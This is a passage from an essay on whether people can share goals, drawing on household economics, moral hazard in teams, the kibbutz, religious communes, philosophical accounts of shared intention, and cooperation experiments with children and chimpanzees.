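Each extra hour of work or load of manure adds less to a plot's harvest than the one before, so a family grows the most food by treating similar plots alike, whoever controls them. Udry compared plots planted with the same crop in the same year by members of the same household, adjusting for size, soil and location. Women's plots yielded less than men's, by more than 30% of the average yield, or by about 20% under a different statistical model. Women's yields were lower even for vegetables, which they tended to specialise in.

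The women farmed as well as the men, but their plots got far less labour from the men of the household, less from the children, and almost none of the manure. Udry estimated that households could have grown about 6% more of the crops in question by dividing the same labour and manure differently between plots. That was a serious loss for people whose incomes averaged less than $100 each.

If a husband and wife wanted the same outcomes, it wouldn't matter whose field got the manure. Even with separate aims, they could both gain if he took over some of her land and paid her for it. Udry argues that couples didn't make this trade because the land a wife receives at marriage guarantees her something of her own, and the villages had no financial asset that could replace it. On this account, the waste comes from both separate aims and the lack of a reliable way to trade.

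Poorer land could also produce such a gap. Udry found that women's plots were no worse on the characteristics the survey measured, but the survey could not measure everything. The gap was still present on plots within 100 metres of home, so long walks to distant fields don't explain it. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, still describe the role of unobserved factors as unresolved.

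Two of Udry's other results make this seem less like a general feature of marriage. Household heads also got higher yields than the other men in the family, mostly their sons, by about 18% of the average. In the Sahel, the poorest of the three regions, men's and women's yields did not differ significantly.

Families were also better at sharing than neighbours were. Spreading labour and manure efficiently across a whole village would have raised output by about 13%, compared with 6% for doing so within households. Udry also cites studies from Canada and Taiwan that rejected the unitary model but found no evidence of waste. Those couples seem to have had different aims and still used their resources efficiently. But Udry regards domestic violence as strong evidence that some households do not reach efficient outcomes.

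### What spouses do when nobody is looking

Researchers cannot tell from a family's spending what each partner would do alone. Ashraf (2009), in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, therefore ran an experiment with 146 married couples at a rural bank in the Philippines. Each person received 200 pesos, about a day's wage. They could take it as a voucher for their own clothes or deposit it in their own account, their spouse's account, or a joint account. The voucher expired within two weeks and nobody else could use it, so a spouse could not easily undo the choice.

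Ashraf assigned the couples at random to three conditions. In the private condition, husband and wife sat in separate rooms and neither knew what the other was being offered. In the public condition, they chose without talking but knew they would see each other's choices afterwards. In the third, they had to discuss each decision before making it.

| Choice | Men, private | Men, public | Men, discussed | Women, private | Women, public | Women, discussed |
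|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes voucher | 25% | 58% | 30% | 38% | 40% | 28% |
| Own account | 52% | 23% | 32% | 54% | 35% | 52% |
| Spouse's or joint account | 23% | 19% | 38% | 8% | 25% | 20% |

Men tended to put the money in their own accounts when their wives wouldn't know, and to spend it on themselves when their wives would find out too late to object. When couples discussed the decision first, the largest group of men gave the money to their wives or put it in a joint account. Some wives argued for this by repeating "remember you have a family", or by saying a child's name until the husband decided.

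Filipino husbands traditionally hand their earnings to their wives, who run the budget. Husbands keep some back often enough that people call it *kupit*, Tagalog for pilfering. But Ashraf found that who controlled the money mattered more than whether that person was the husband or the wife. Men saved when their choices were private and spent when they were public, mainly if their wives decided what the household saved. Women whose husbands decided behaved in much the same way. These groups were small. Only about a quarter of the men, or roughly a dozen in each condition, said that their wives alone made the savings decisions.

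Under the rule adopted earlier, a conflict matters if it leads someone to pay, bargain, hide something or leave. Some of these spouses hid money, and some also paid to do it. In another set of choices, 21% of participants turned down the 200 pesos in cash for a smaller sum paid straight into an account. Men gave up an average of about 22 pesos in private and 9 in public. Some people said they didn't trust themselves with cash, so not all of these choices were meant to keep money from a spouse.

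Open conflict was less common than these choices might suggest. In private interviews, 36% of the men and 39% of the women said that they and their spouse had conflicts over money. One woman was so angry after such a conflict that she refused to do her husband's laundry for three weeks. Some couples who reported no conflict may have avoided it because the husband quietly kept back part of his pay.

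The experiment also gives some evidence against the claim. Nearly a quarter of the men in the private condition put the money in their wife's account or a joint one, although they could have kept it without her knowing. A few may have done so only because she already had an account and they did not, and one decision about a day's wage is weak evidence about a marriage. But an aligned husband would behave this way, and an average difference between conditions cannot show that every couple has a conflict that matters.

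Ashraf also offered to put money into a savings account in the name of the couple's child. Husbands and wives were both willing to give up a significant amount of cash for this, whether they chose in private, in public or after talking it over. Many spouses who would hide a day's wage from each other still both wanted to save for their child.

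## Pooled work: firms, partnerships and communes

Couples usually pool their money because they already share a home. Colleagues pool their work to produce something, and they often agree on what it should be. Every partner in a law firm wants the firm to do well, but each may prefer that somebody else stay late to finish the contract.

### Hidden effort and hidden information

Economists call someone who wants a task done a principal, and someone who acts on their behalf an agent. Managers and employees fit this description, as do clients and lawyers, and LaCroix also applies the terms to people and AI systems. Problems arise when the agent both has different aims from the principal and can do or know something that the principal cannot see.

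Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on this problem, which he had met soon after university while working as a corporate planner. Holmström (2016) recalls in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom hired him to collect data from its factories for a huge mathematical model, which would help headquarters decide where to invest. The people at the factories were deeply suspicious of him and wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory the money it needed. After some months he suggested abandoning the project, partly because he could no longer trust the data.

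Effort can be hidden too. In the standard model, the agent chooses an effort *e*, which costs them *c*(*e*). Output is *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is luck. The principal sees *x* but neither *e* nor *ε*, pays the agent an amount *s*(*x*) and keeps the rest. When output is low, the principal cannot tell whether the cause was low effort or bad luck.

The problem disappears if luck plays no part, because the principal can pay a wage for reaching the target and nothing for missing it. It also disappears if the agent doesn't mind risk, because the principal can then rent the business to the agent, as some taxi firms rent cabs to drivers by the day. A driver who pays a fixed fee and keeps all the fares bears the whole cost of slacking, and so works as hard as is efficient. But most people mind risk, and a driver with children may not want the week's income to depend on the weather. The best contract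 is then a compromise in which pay depends partly on results and the driver works less hard than the two would have agreed on if the firm could see the driver's effort.

Paying for results brings an employee's aims closer to whatever the employer measures, which may not be what the employer wants. Holmström gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. After 25 years of work on incentives, he concluded that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives and sometimes shouldn't pay for performance at all.

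### Teams with a single goal

An organisation can go wrong even when everybody in it wants the same thing. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) starts with "a particularly simple form of organization", the team. His collaborator Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Its members are fully aligned, at least about the work, so their only problem is working out who should know what and who should decide what.

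Airline reservations were an early application. Suppose an airline has one seat left and two clerks in different cities, each with a 50% chance of getting a customer. Selling the seat once earns £100, while selling it twice loses £100 overall, because the airline has to compensate a passenger.

- If both clerks may sell, they sell the seat once half the time and twice a quarter of the time, for an average gain of £25.
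- If only one clerk may sell, the average gain is £50.
- If the clerks can phone each other, they sell the seat whenever either has a customer, which is three quarters of the time, for an average gain of £75.

The phone line is therefore worth £25 per seat. Without it, the clerks either double-book or turn customers away, even though they want exactly the same outcome. So mistakes and missed chances are poor evidence that colleagues have different aims. But if each clerk earned a commission, one might invent a customer to hold the seat, and the phone line would be worth less.

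Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asked how the head of a conglomerate could get its managers to behave "as if they formed a team". The basic idea is to raise each manager's pay by a pound for every extra pound of profit the whole conglomerate makes. With ten managers, however, each extra pound of profit would cost ten pounds in pay, so the head has to recover the money by charging each manager an amount that does not depend on what that manager reports.

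### Why two partners do too little

Partners who share all their output have no head to collect such charges. Suppose two partners' efforts, *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, produce an output of *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>. An effort of *e* costs the partner who makes it *e*²/2, so each extra bit of work is harder than the last. At the margin, another unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs *e*, so the efficient effort is 1 each. Output is then 2, each partner's cost is 1/2, and the surplus is 1.

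If the partners split the output equally, one who works harder bears the whole cost of the extra effort but gets only half of the extra output, so each stops at *e* = 1/2. Output is then 1, the costs are 1/8 each, and the surplus falls to 3/4. Each partner ends up with 3/8 instead of 1/2.

Both would rather that both worked at 1. But if one does, a selfish partner does better by easing off to 1/2, which gives the slacker 5/8 and leaves the hard worker with 1/4. The loss grows quickly with the number of partners, because each of *n* partners gets only 1/*n* of what they add:

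| Partners | Effort by each | Surplus | Efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

Dividing the output differently would not solve this. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proved that when partners can see only their total output, no rule that always divides all of it among them can make selfish partners choose the efficient efforts. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) gives a full proof, which covers even rules under which pay jumps at some level of output.

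To illustrate the proof, suppose ten partners produce £1 less than the efficient level. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut every partner's pay by enough to have deterred them. At the efficient level, a partner who produces £1 less saves about £1 worth of effort, so each partner has to lose about £1, or about £10 in total. But output has fallen by only £1, and the partners must share out everything that is left, so their combined loss can be only £1.

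Border's version assumes that each partner cares only about their own pay and effort, so the theorem describes what selfish partners would do and is not evidence that partners are selfish. People who are far from fully aligned can still work together quite well. If each of two partners values the other's welfare at half of their own (a welfare trade-off ratio of 0.5), each chooses an effort of 3/4 and the surplus is 15/16, so the loss shrinks from 1/4 to 1/16. A hundred partners who all felt that way about one another would get about three quarters of the possible surplus, compared with 2% if they were selfish.

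### An outsider who keeps the money

Selfish partners can also reach the efficient result if they are willing to give some output away. In Border's example, each partner gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it doesn't. For the two partners above, a bonus of 3/4 each would be enough, because a partner who works at 1 has 1/4 left after the cost of effort, while one who slacks gets nothing.

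The partners would struggle to enforce this themselves, because if they narrowly missed the target, they would have to throw away their whole output and would surely be tempted to share it instead. An outsider who gets whatever the partners don't has no such temptation. Holmström saw this as an advantage of firms with outside owners over partnerships. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that firms exist so that somebody monitors the workers, but VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that Holmström's shareholders are useful even if they do no monitoring.

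The scheme has weaknesses. If one partner expects the other to do nothing, the best response is also to do nothing, so both may stay idle. The outsider gains if the partners just miss the target, and might arrange for them to miss it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the scheme does not work in general when the partners dislike risk. He considered a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the partners if output is too low. The remaining partner can collect what the others lose, so the money can stay within the team, but a law firm seems unlikely to adopt such a contract.

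Even where the bonus works, each partner would still like to be paid without doing the work. Like the selfish wife in Becker's household, the partners cooperate because of how somebody else hands out the money, so an outsider can't infer from a firm's efficiency that its staff share a goal.

### Fruit pickers who slowed down

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) draws evidence about what workers want from the personnel records of a British fruit farm. At first, the farm paid each picker according to how much they picked relative to the average in their field. A fast picker raised the average, which lowered everyone else's pay. If all the pickers had doubled their speed, they would have picked twice as much fruit for the same pay.

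The farm then switched to piece rates, so one person's speed no longer reduced anyone else's pay. The average worker's productivity rose by at least 50%. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that pickers under the old scheme had given some weight to the harm they did to others, though less than to their own pay. They had held back more when they worked alongside friends.

Concern for others is only part of the explanation. Pickers held back where they could see one another, but not where a taller crop hid them. Someone who only wanted their friends to earn more would have slowed down behind the tall plants too. The pickers may have feared that others would resent them, or slowed down on the understanding that everyone else would do the same. The Filipino husbands in Ashraf's study also changed their behaviour according to who would find out.

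The farm's records come from before and after a single change, so seasonal differences could explain some of the overall gap. They less easily explain why visibility mattered.

Whatever their motives, the pickers were partly aligned with one another and in conflict with the farm over the same piece of work. By going slowly together, they earned about as much for less effort, while the farm got less fruit for its money. The conflict meets the test adopted earlier because it changed behavior on both sides. The pickers held back, and the farm changed its pay scheme. There is also no single answer to whether colleagues are aligned, because closer alignment among the pickers made things worse for their employer.

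Comparing workers helps employers separate effort from luck. If everyone in a field picks little on the same day, the fruit is probably poor. Holmström warns that comparison can also harm cooperation or encourage collusion among people who work together. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) survey five decades of such theory in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* and find that either group pay or competition can work better, depending on the organisation.

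Friends affect one another's work even when neither's pay depends on the other's output. In *Social Incentives in the Workplace* (2009), Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul studied pickers on piece rates and found that people worked faster alongside friends who were more able than they were, and slower alongside friends who were less able. Workers who were more able than their friends gave up about 10% of their earnings by slowing down. They evidently wanted something besides money, perhaps to match their friends' pace.

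### The kibbutz

A kibbutz is a much larger partnership, and its founders set out to change what people wanted. Socialist Jewish immigrants founded the first one in 1910, south of the Sea of Galilee. They hoped to create a "new human being" who cared more about the group than about themselves. Members shared all income equally, owned no private property and ate in communal dining halls. For many years, their children lived together in houses separate from their parents'. By about 2010, some 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim, though most had stopped sharing everything equally.

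That is an average of nearly 450 people per kibbutz. Selfish partners like those in the worked example would have done almost no work in a group that size. Kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israeli Jews in all four censuses between 1961 and 1995, when every kibbutz still had full equal sharing. Case studies also found that members were more motivated than outsiders.

Long hours need not mean hard work. In a 2005 survey, members of kibbutzim that still shared everything rated their community's work ethic lower than members of less equal kibbutzim did, even when the kibbutzim were similarly wealthy. They also reported a better social atmosphere. These are opinions, but they suggest that equal sharing reduced effort somewhat, without causing anything like the collapse that the model predicts.

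The founders had a practical reason to agree on equal shares as well as an ideological one. They were young, newly arrived and similar in expected ability, and malaria could leave half the workforce too sick to work on a given day. No one knew who would turn out to be strong or sick, so equal sharing was good insurance for everyone. Once people knew how much they could earn, the most productive could do better elsewhere.

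The economist Ran Abramitzky used linked census records to see who left Israel's kibbutzim. Of 1,577 members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343 had left by 1995. In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, Abramitzky reports that those who left were better educated and more skilled than those who stayed. People who move from other rural areas to cities also tend to be more skilled, but the pattern was stronger for kibbutzim. People who joined a kibbutz had earned about 20% less beforehand than those who stayed outside. A reviewer of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* urges care in extending these results beyond the twelve years they cover.

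Kibbutzim deliberately made it hard to leave by letting members take little with them. As Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you", but not your house or your share of the swimming pool. For many years, kibbutzim also discouraged members from getting qualifications that would be useful outside. For example, they did not let members study law even after they began to permit degrees in subjects such as agronomy.

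In the late 1980s, many kibbutzim that had borrowed heavily got into financial trouble. Abramitzky's *The Limits of Equality* compares kibbutzim that the crisis hit much harder with those it hit less. Kibbutzim that were still wealthy lost fewer members and could maintain more equality, because anyone who left would lose access to that wealth. A growing high-tech industry was also offering skilled workers better pay, and commitment to socialism had been weakening with each generation, as younger members had been born into a life their grandparents had chosen.

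By 2004, only about 15% of kibbutzim still had full equal sharing. Most had moved to a "safety net" model, in which members keep part of what they earn and share the rest. Belief made some difference, as kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to have kept equal shares. Money also made a difference, even for teenagers, who got higher grades and dropped out of school less often once their kibbutz had moved away from equal sharing.

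### Why some communes lasted

Nineteenth-century Americans founded hundreds of communes, and most failed quickly. The anthropologist Richard Sosis examined 200 of them and found that 39% of the religious ones were still going after twenty years, compared with 6% of the secular ones.

One explanation is that religious communes asked more of their members. Someone who plans to live off others' work has little reason to give up meat, alcohol, property and contact with outsiders, so such demands might keep slackers away. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea by recording the rules and rituals of 83 communes. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but in secular communes such demands made no clear difference.

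If sacrifice worked only by deterring slackers, it should have worked for socialists too, so religious belief seems to have added something. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, Sosis asks how people manage to bear the immediate burdens of ritual for benefits that come much later. Belief may make those burdens feel lighter, so a believer would willingly attend a three-hour service that an impostor would find unbearable. But these data are historical, and the direction of cause is uncertain, because communes that survive longer also have more time to add rules.

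In *Does It Pay To Pray?*, Ruffle and Sosis (2003) tested the link between ritual and cooperation. They paired anonymous members of the same kibbutz and gave each pair access to an envelope of 100 shekels. Each person chose how much to take out. If their claims totaled more than 100 shekels, both got nothing. Otherwise, the researchers increased what was left by half and divided it equally between the pair.

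Each shekel left in the envelope became 1.5 shekels, of which the person who left it got only 0.75. As in the partnership, a selfish player would take too much, while one who cared equally about both players would leave everything. Religious men took less than religious women or secular members of either sex, and those men who attended communal prayers more often took less still. In Orthodox Judaism, communal prayer is mainly a duty for men, so this fits the idea that shared ritual promotes cooperation, though more cooperative men may also go to synagogue more often. Either way, these men left money for someone who would never know who they were, which we would expect less after seeing how the fruit pickers behaved.

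The Shakers, a Christian sect that held property in common, survived for more than two centuries. Coşgel (2021) reports in *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* that their farms were as productive as nearby family farms and larger commercial ones. The Shakers were also celibate, so no member had children to favour over everyone else's. This removed a common source of conflict, but it meant that the sect had to recruit every new member from outside.

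Long-lived communities used several methods at once, with different implications for the substantial version of the universal misalignment claim, which holds that every relationship contains conflicts that matter. Kibbutzim put applicants through a trial of a year or two before members voted on whether to admit them. A commune that selects its members is still fair evidence for testing the claim, because if the selection works, the members do want the same things.

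A commune needs to monitor its members only if some would work less hard unwatched, and it needs to make leaving costly, for example by keeping a departing member's house, only if some want to leave. A commune that depends on such measures is managing conflicts of interest, and its survival is evidence that it manages them well. Even the most idealistic kibbutzim worried about slackers and lost some of their ablest members, so none of these communities looks free of significant conflicts.

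But the claim is about every relationship, and a community can contain conflict without every pair of members being in conflict. Willing work and money left for a stranger both suggest that belief can bring people's aims much closer than a selfish model predicts. The strongest evidence would come from people who stayed when they could easily have left and been better off. A skilled engineer who stayed in a bankrupt kibbutz in 1990, despite being able to earn much more in Tel Aviv, had little reason to do so except attachment to the place, its people or its ideals.

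## Acting together: what people share when they share a goal

The local version of the universal misalignment claim is that people cannot share a goal even for a single task. Small jobs are the best test of it. Two people who paint a house together need to agree on little besides the painting, and only for a weekend, whereas kibbutz members had to agree for decades on how to live.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether people are acting together. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined the same people making the same movements as members of a dance company, performing a piece set in that park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that only the dancers are doing something together. They have a shared intention, meaning that they intend to do it together, but philosophers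 disagree about what such an intention consists of.

### Painting a house for different reasons

Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary intentions, of the kind a person has when planning a trip. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, sets out five conditions that are jointly enough for it. Suppose Ann and Ben are going to paint a house:

- Each intends that the two of them paint the house. It is not enough for Ann to intend to paint while expecting Ben to do the same.
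- Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Ann is not planning to force Ben to paint.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that they adjust to each other as they work.
- Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only then, other things being equal. Perhaps painting alone is no fun, or the job needs two people, or they have promised each other.
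- All of this is out in the open between them.

Bratman uses "paint the house" in a sense that also covers two people who happen to be painting it at the same time, so that he doesn't define acting together in terms of itself. His other conditions are what make the painting a joint activity.

The requirement that plans "mesh" is that each person intends them to fit together, even if they don't yet. Ann may want the house green all over and Ben may want it purple. They can still share the intention to paint it if each intends to settle on a plan they can both carry out, but they will have to bargain about the colour.

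Cooperation follows from the way intentions normally work. Someone who intends a result has to find the means to it and avoid plans that would prevent it. Ann intends, in part, that Ben paint, so if he needs somebody to hold the ladder and she easily could, it would be irrational for her to knowingly let the job fail by not helping. She would not be under this rational pressure to help if she merely expected him to paint. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) illustrates the difference with two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks beside them at the same pace. All three avoid bumping into one another, each does what suits them best given what the others do, and they all know this. But the stranger may be hoping for a chance to hold the friends up, and need not be willing to help if one of them stumbles.

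None of the conditions concerns why Ann and Ben want to paint. In a lecture, Bratman (2014) gave the two painters different reasons: one can't stand the colour of the house and the other can't stand the mildew. They are not fully aligned, because they would probably disagree if they had to choose between a new colour with the mildew left in place and a clean coat of the old colour. But one job can deal with both complaints, so they can both want it done. Legislators from rival parties can likewise pass a law together, even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

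People who share an activity can have different motives, but only within limits. Someone who joins in only to gain control over the other person may not be sharing the activity at all.

David Velleman raised a difficulty for the idea that Ann can intend that she and Ben both paint. A person can intend only what they take to be theirs to settle. If Ann can settle whether they both paint, Ben seems to have no say, and if she can't, she can only hope that they will. Velleman proposed that each intends to take part on condition that the other does. Critics replied that two such conditional intentions may not settle whether they paint, since both people would be keeping to them even if neither ever painted.

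Bratman's answer relies on each person continuing if the other does. Ann can be confident that her intention helps to sustain Ben's, and that the two intentions together will get the house painted. Similarly, she can intend to spend the afternoon sunbathing if she has good reason to expect sun, although she doesn't control the weather. Some philosophers think it is wrong to predict a partner's actions as one predicts the weather. However, Ann can predict that Ben will turn up on Saturday without thinking that he has no choice. People who know each other well make such predictions all the time.

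The conditions may also seem too elaborate for anyone to have in mind while painting. Bratman replies that much of their content can be implicit and can show in how people respond when one lets another down. He also claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so there may be simpler ways to share an intention. Even one way of sharing a goal would refute the claim that people never do.

### Searle's "we intend"

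Searle argued that "we intend" is a basic attitude, which exists in the minds of individuals but cannot be analysed into a collection of "I intend" or anything else simpler. He imagined business school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each intends to do their part in helping humanity by pursuing their own interests, and believes that the others intend the same. They aren't acting together, yet they satisfy an earlier account by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, which required only an intention to do one's part and suitable beliefs about success and about the other members.

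The graduates are a problem for Tuomela and Miller, but Bratman's conditions seem to exclude them. The graduates do not intend to fit their plans to one another's, and one who heard that the rest of the class had become monks would presumably carry on making money.

Searle also doesn't say how people's intentions must be related for them to share a goal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and this relation is what matters most for alignment. On his view, someone pushing a stalled car can have the attitude "we are pushing the car" even if the apparent helper is only stretching before a run or is a hallucination. Two people could likewise each have a "we intend" attitude while one means to go to the beach and the other to the library.

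### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert starts from what people owe each other when they act together. In an example from *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), José and Marta are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking or to rebuke him for stopping, and a passer-by does not. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which José and Marta made when each openly expressed readiness to be committed with the other to the goal of getting to the bank. Since they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the other to continue until both agree to stop.

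The parties to a commitment can agree at the start that either may end it. For example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks along with him on the understanding that they will continue only as long as it suits them both, so she can stop when she likes.

Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these are ordinary moral obligations, such as those created by promises, and that people can act together without them. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, who championed self-interest, could sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations". Wicked activities also make it hard to claim that acting together always creates obligations. If two men are raiding a village, it seems odd to say that the lazy one is obliged to do more of the looting.

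Gilbert replies that the obligations she means are not moral. The keener raider has the standing to make the demand, although he ought not to make it and the other ought not to comply. This is coherent, but she also holds that such obligations bind people even when their partners coerced them into joining, which is much harder to accept. Many philosophers also think that people may sometimes withdraw without permission. Others suspect that her account is circular, because expressing readiness to each other already seems to be something people do together.

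On Gilbert's account, a collective goal need not match anybody's personal goal. Marta may plan to start a quarrel halfway to the bank so that they give up, and José may plan to complain about his knee for the same reason. According to Gilbert, they still have the collective goal of getting there. On Bratman's account, they share no intention, because neither intends that they reach the bank.

Gilbert's account may well fit ordinary language. But if two people can have a "collective goal" that both are trying to defeat, having one is no evidence that they want the same outcome. Evidence against the local version therefore has to come from people who meet something like Bratman's conditions. The obligations Gilbert describes may still help explain why people finish a job after they have stopped enjoying it.

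### Wanting the same thing and missing it

The airline clerks with one seat to sell could miss the outcome they both wanted because neither knew whether the other had a customer. Game theorists study a simpler case called Hi-Lo, in which two players know all the payoffs and choose A or B without communicating:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 2 each | 0 each |
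| You choose B | 0 each | 1 each |

The players always get the same amount, so within the game they are fully aligned. A is the obvious choice, but standard game theory does not easily explain why.

In the standard theory, each player chooses the best response to what they expect the other to do. Suppose a player thinks the other will choose A with probability *p*. Choosing A is then worth 2*p* on average and choosing B is worth 1 − *p*, so A is better if *p* is more than 1/3. But *p* depends on what the other player expects, which depends on what they think the first player expects. If both expect A, each does best by choosing A, and the same is true of B. The theory does not determine which expectation the players should start from.

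If a player assumes that the other will pick at random, *p* is 1/2, so A is worth 1 and B is worth only 1/2. The player then correctly chooses A, but this assumption treats the other player as someone who isn't thinking, and the puzzle was about two rational players who know each other to be rational.

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others developed a different solution, called team reasoning. Each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?" They compare the four possible pairs of choices, see that the best is for both to choose A, and choose A. Each player needs some confidence that the other is reasoning the same way, but even if the other would otherwise choose B, a probability above 1/3 is enough to make A the better choice.

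Theorists also apply team reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperating in Hi-Lo, by contrast, requires no sacrifice, so the game shows that people may need to think as a team even when they have no reason to be selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether team reasoning also explains people's commitment to a joint activity.

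Even team reasoning doesn't help if A and B are both worth 1, because "What should we do?" then has two equally good answers. The players need a signal or a custom to choose between them. So full alignment is not enough for people to coordinate, and Bratman's painters show that it is not necessary either.

### What three-year-olds do when a partner stops

While everything is going well, it is hard to tell whether two people are acting together. Psychologists have therefore studied what young children do when their partner stops, or when the children could take their own reward and leave.

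Felix Warneken and colleagues had 18-month-olds play four games with an adult, such as one where each person worked one side of a device to get a toy out. The adult then stopped playing for no reason, and the children tried to get the adult to start again. In a later experiment, children did this even when they could have played in much the same way alone. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, takes this to mean that the children saw the adult as more than a useful tool.

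The children may simply have liked playing with the adult. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes a 2009 experiment by Maria Gräfenhain and others that was designed to separate enjoyment from commitment. An adult explicitly invited some two- and three-year-olds to play together, played with all the children, and then stopped. Three-year-olds tried to bring the adult back more often if the adult had invited them, but the invitation made no such difference among two-year-olds. This suggests that a sense of commitment develops later than the wish to keep a playmate.

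*Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013), a later study, tested what three-year-olds think a commitment involves. The researchers gave 36 German children a puzzle to complete alongside a large puppet. Half the children agreed to play with the puppet and shared one board with it, while the other half worked next to it on their own boards. Several things then went wrong during the task.

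The puppet's cap fell off on the way to fetch some missing blocks, and the puppet stopped to put it back on. Of the children who had agreed to play together, 67% waited or helped, compared with 20% of those who had not. The puppet later knocked over its puzzle. Before the experimenter noticed, 44% of the children who were playing together had begun to repair the damage, and none of the others had. But the children who were playing together had another reason to hurry, because the puzzle was partly their own.

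At the end, the puppet refused to tidy up its share of the blocks. Gräfenhain and colleagues repeated this part with another 36 children. Across the two studies, 86% of the children who had played together put away all the blocks, compared with 58% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant in either study alone. In the first study, children who had played together were more likely to put blocks in the puppet's container as well as their own, but there was little difference in the second.

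The commitment did not clearly extend to loyalty or sharing. Most children declined to tell on the puppet when it cheated, but those who had played separately were about as likely to do so as those who had played together. The two groups also showed no clear difference in how they divided stickers with the puppet afterwards. In the second study, the puppet had its back turned during the sharing, and children who had played together kept an average of 5.4 of the nine stickers for themselves. Like the British fruit pickers, they may have been more considerate when their partner could see them.

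Katharina Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello had pairs of three-year-olds work together for rewards, and made one child's reward available early. That child could have taken it and left, but typically held off and kept working until the other child had a reward too. This is good evidence against the local version, because the child passed up an easy chance to put their own interests first.

Other experiments suggest that children think leaving a shared game needs an excuse. Three-year-olds protest when a partner breaks off a game they had agreed to play, but they protest less if the partner excuses themselves first. When children want to leave such a game, they often tell the partner they are leaving or ask permission. We would expect much the same from Gilbert's example of José and Marta.

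It is less certain that the children understand commitment as philosophers do. *The Sense of Commitment* points out that the strict notion requires understanding common knowledge, which may be beyond very young children, even if they respond to commitments "in some sense". In *Should I stay or should I go?*, three-year-olds reacted the same way whether a partner left a joint game to have fun elsewhere or to help someone in distress. An adult would surely be more forgiving of a partner who left to help. Children this young seem to notice that a partner has left before they can judge whether the reason was good.

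### Chimpanzees with the same problem

Warneken's team also tried their games with young chimpanzees raised by people. When the adult stopped playing, the chimpanzees ignored the adult and looked for a way to succeed alone. Greenberg and colleagues gave pairs of chimpanzees a joint task in which one animal's reward arrived early. According to Tomasello, that chimpanzee almost always took the reward and left.

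Chimpanzees can cooperate. They will open a door to let in a helper when a task needs two, choose the more effective of two helpers, and hand over the tool their partner needs. But when they can get equally good food alone or with a partner, they choose each option equally often, while children prefer to work together.

Two experiments by Shona Duguid and colleagues are especially relevant to Hi-Lo. In the first, two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared a few metres away. They could get the bananas only if both left their raisins. Usually one just ran for the bananas and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they did much worse, and they never called or gestured to each other before setting off, whereas children in the same position often did.

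In the second, two chimpanzees had to choose the same box from several equally good ones, and they found this very difficult. Some pairs eventually settled on a favourite box, but when the researchers re-paired these successful animals, the new pairs took just as long to coordinate. Children coordinated quickly and got faster with each new partner. The chimpanzees had no conflict over the boxes, since neither could get anything unless they matched. They had learned to choose a particular box, while the children had apparently learned to look for whichever box their partner would choose.

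Researchers dispute how deep the difference goes. Suchak, Eppley and colleagues (2014), in *Ape duos and trios*, let 11 untrained chimpanzees choose their own partners for a task in which two or three animals had to work together to pull in a tray of food. The chimpanzees succeeded 3,565 times and improved with practice. Chimpanzees may therefore do worse in other experiments partly because they cannot choose their partners.

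Later studies also qualify Warneken's result. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* calls the evidence mixed, because chimpanzees in some other experiments did gesture to bring a partner back to a task. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* describes two chimpanzees that reached out to their partners or touched them on the shoulder when the partners would not help pull a heavy box.

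Bonobos seem to behave more like the children. They try to restart games when a human stops playing. When Raphaela Heesen's team interrupted bonobos, those that had been grooming each other were more likely to resume than those that had been grooming or playing alone. Heesen's team saw this as a sign of joint commitment. Tomasello thinks the bonobos may simply prefer company. He points out that the experiments with children compare two kinds of social play, only one of which began with an agreement.

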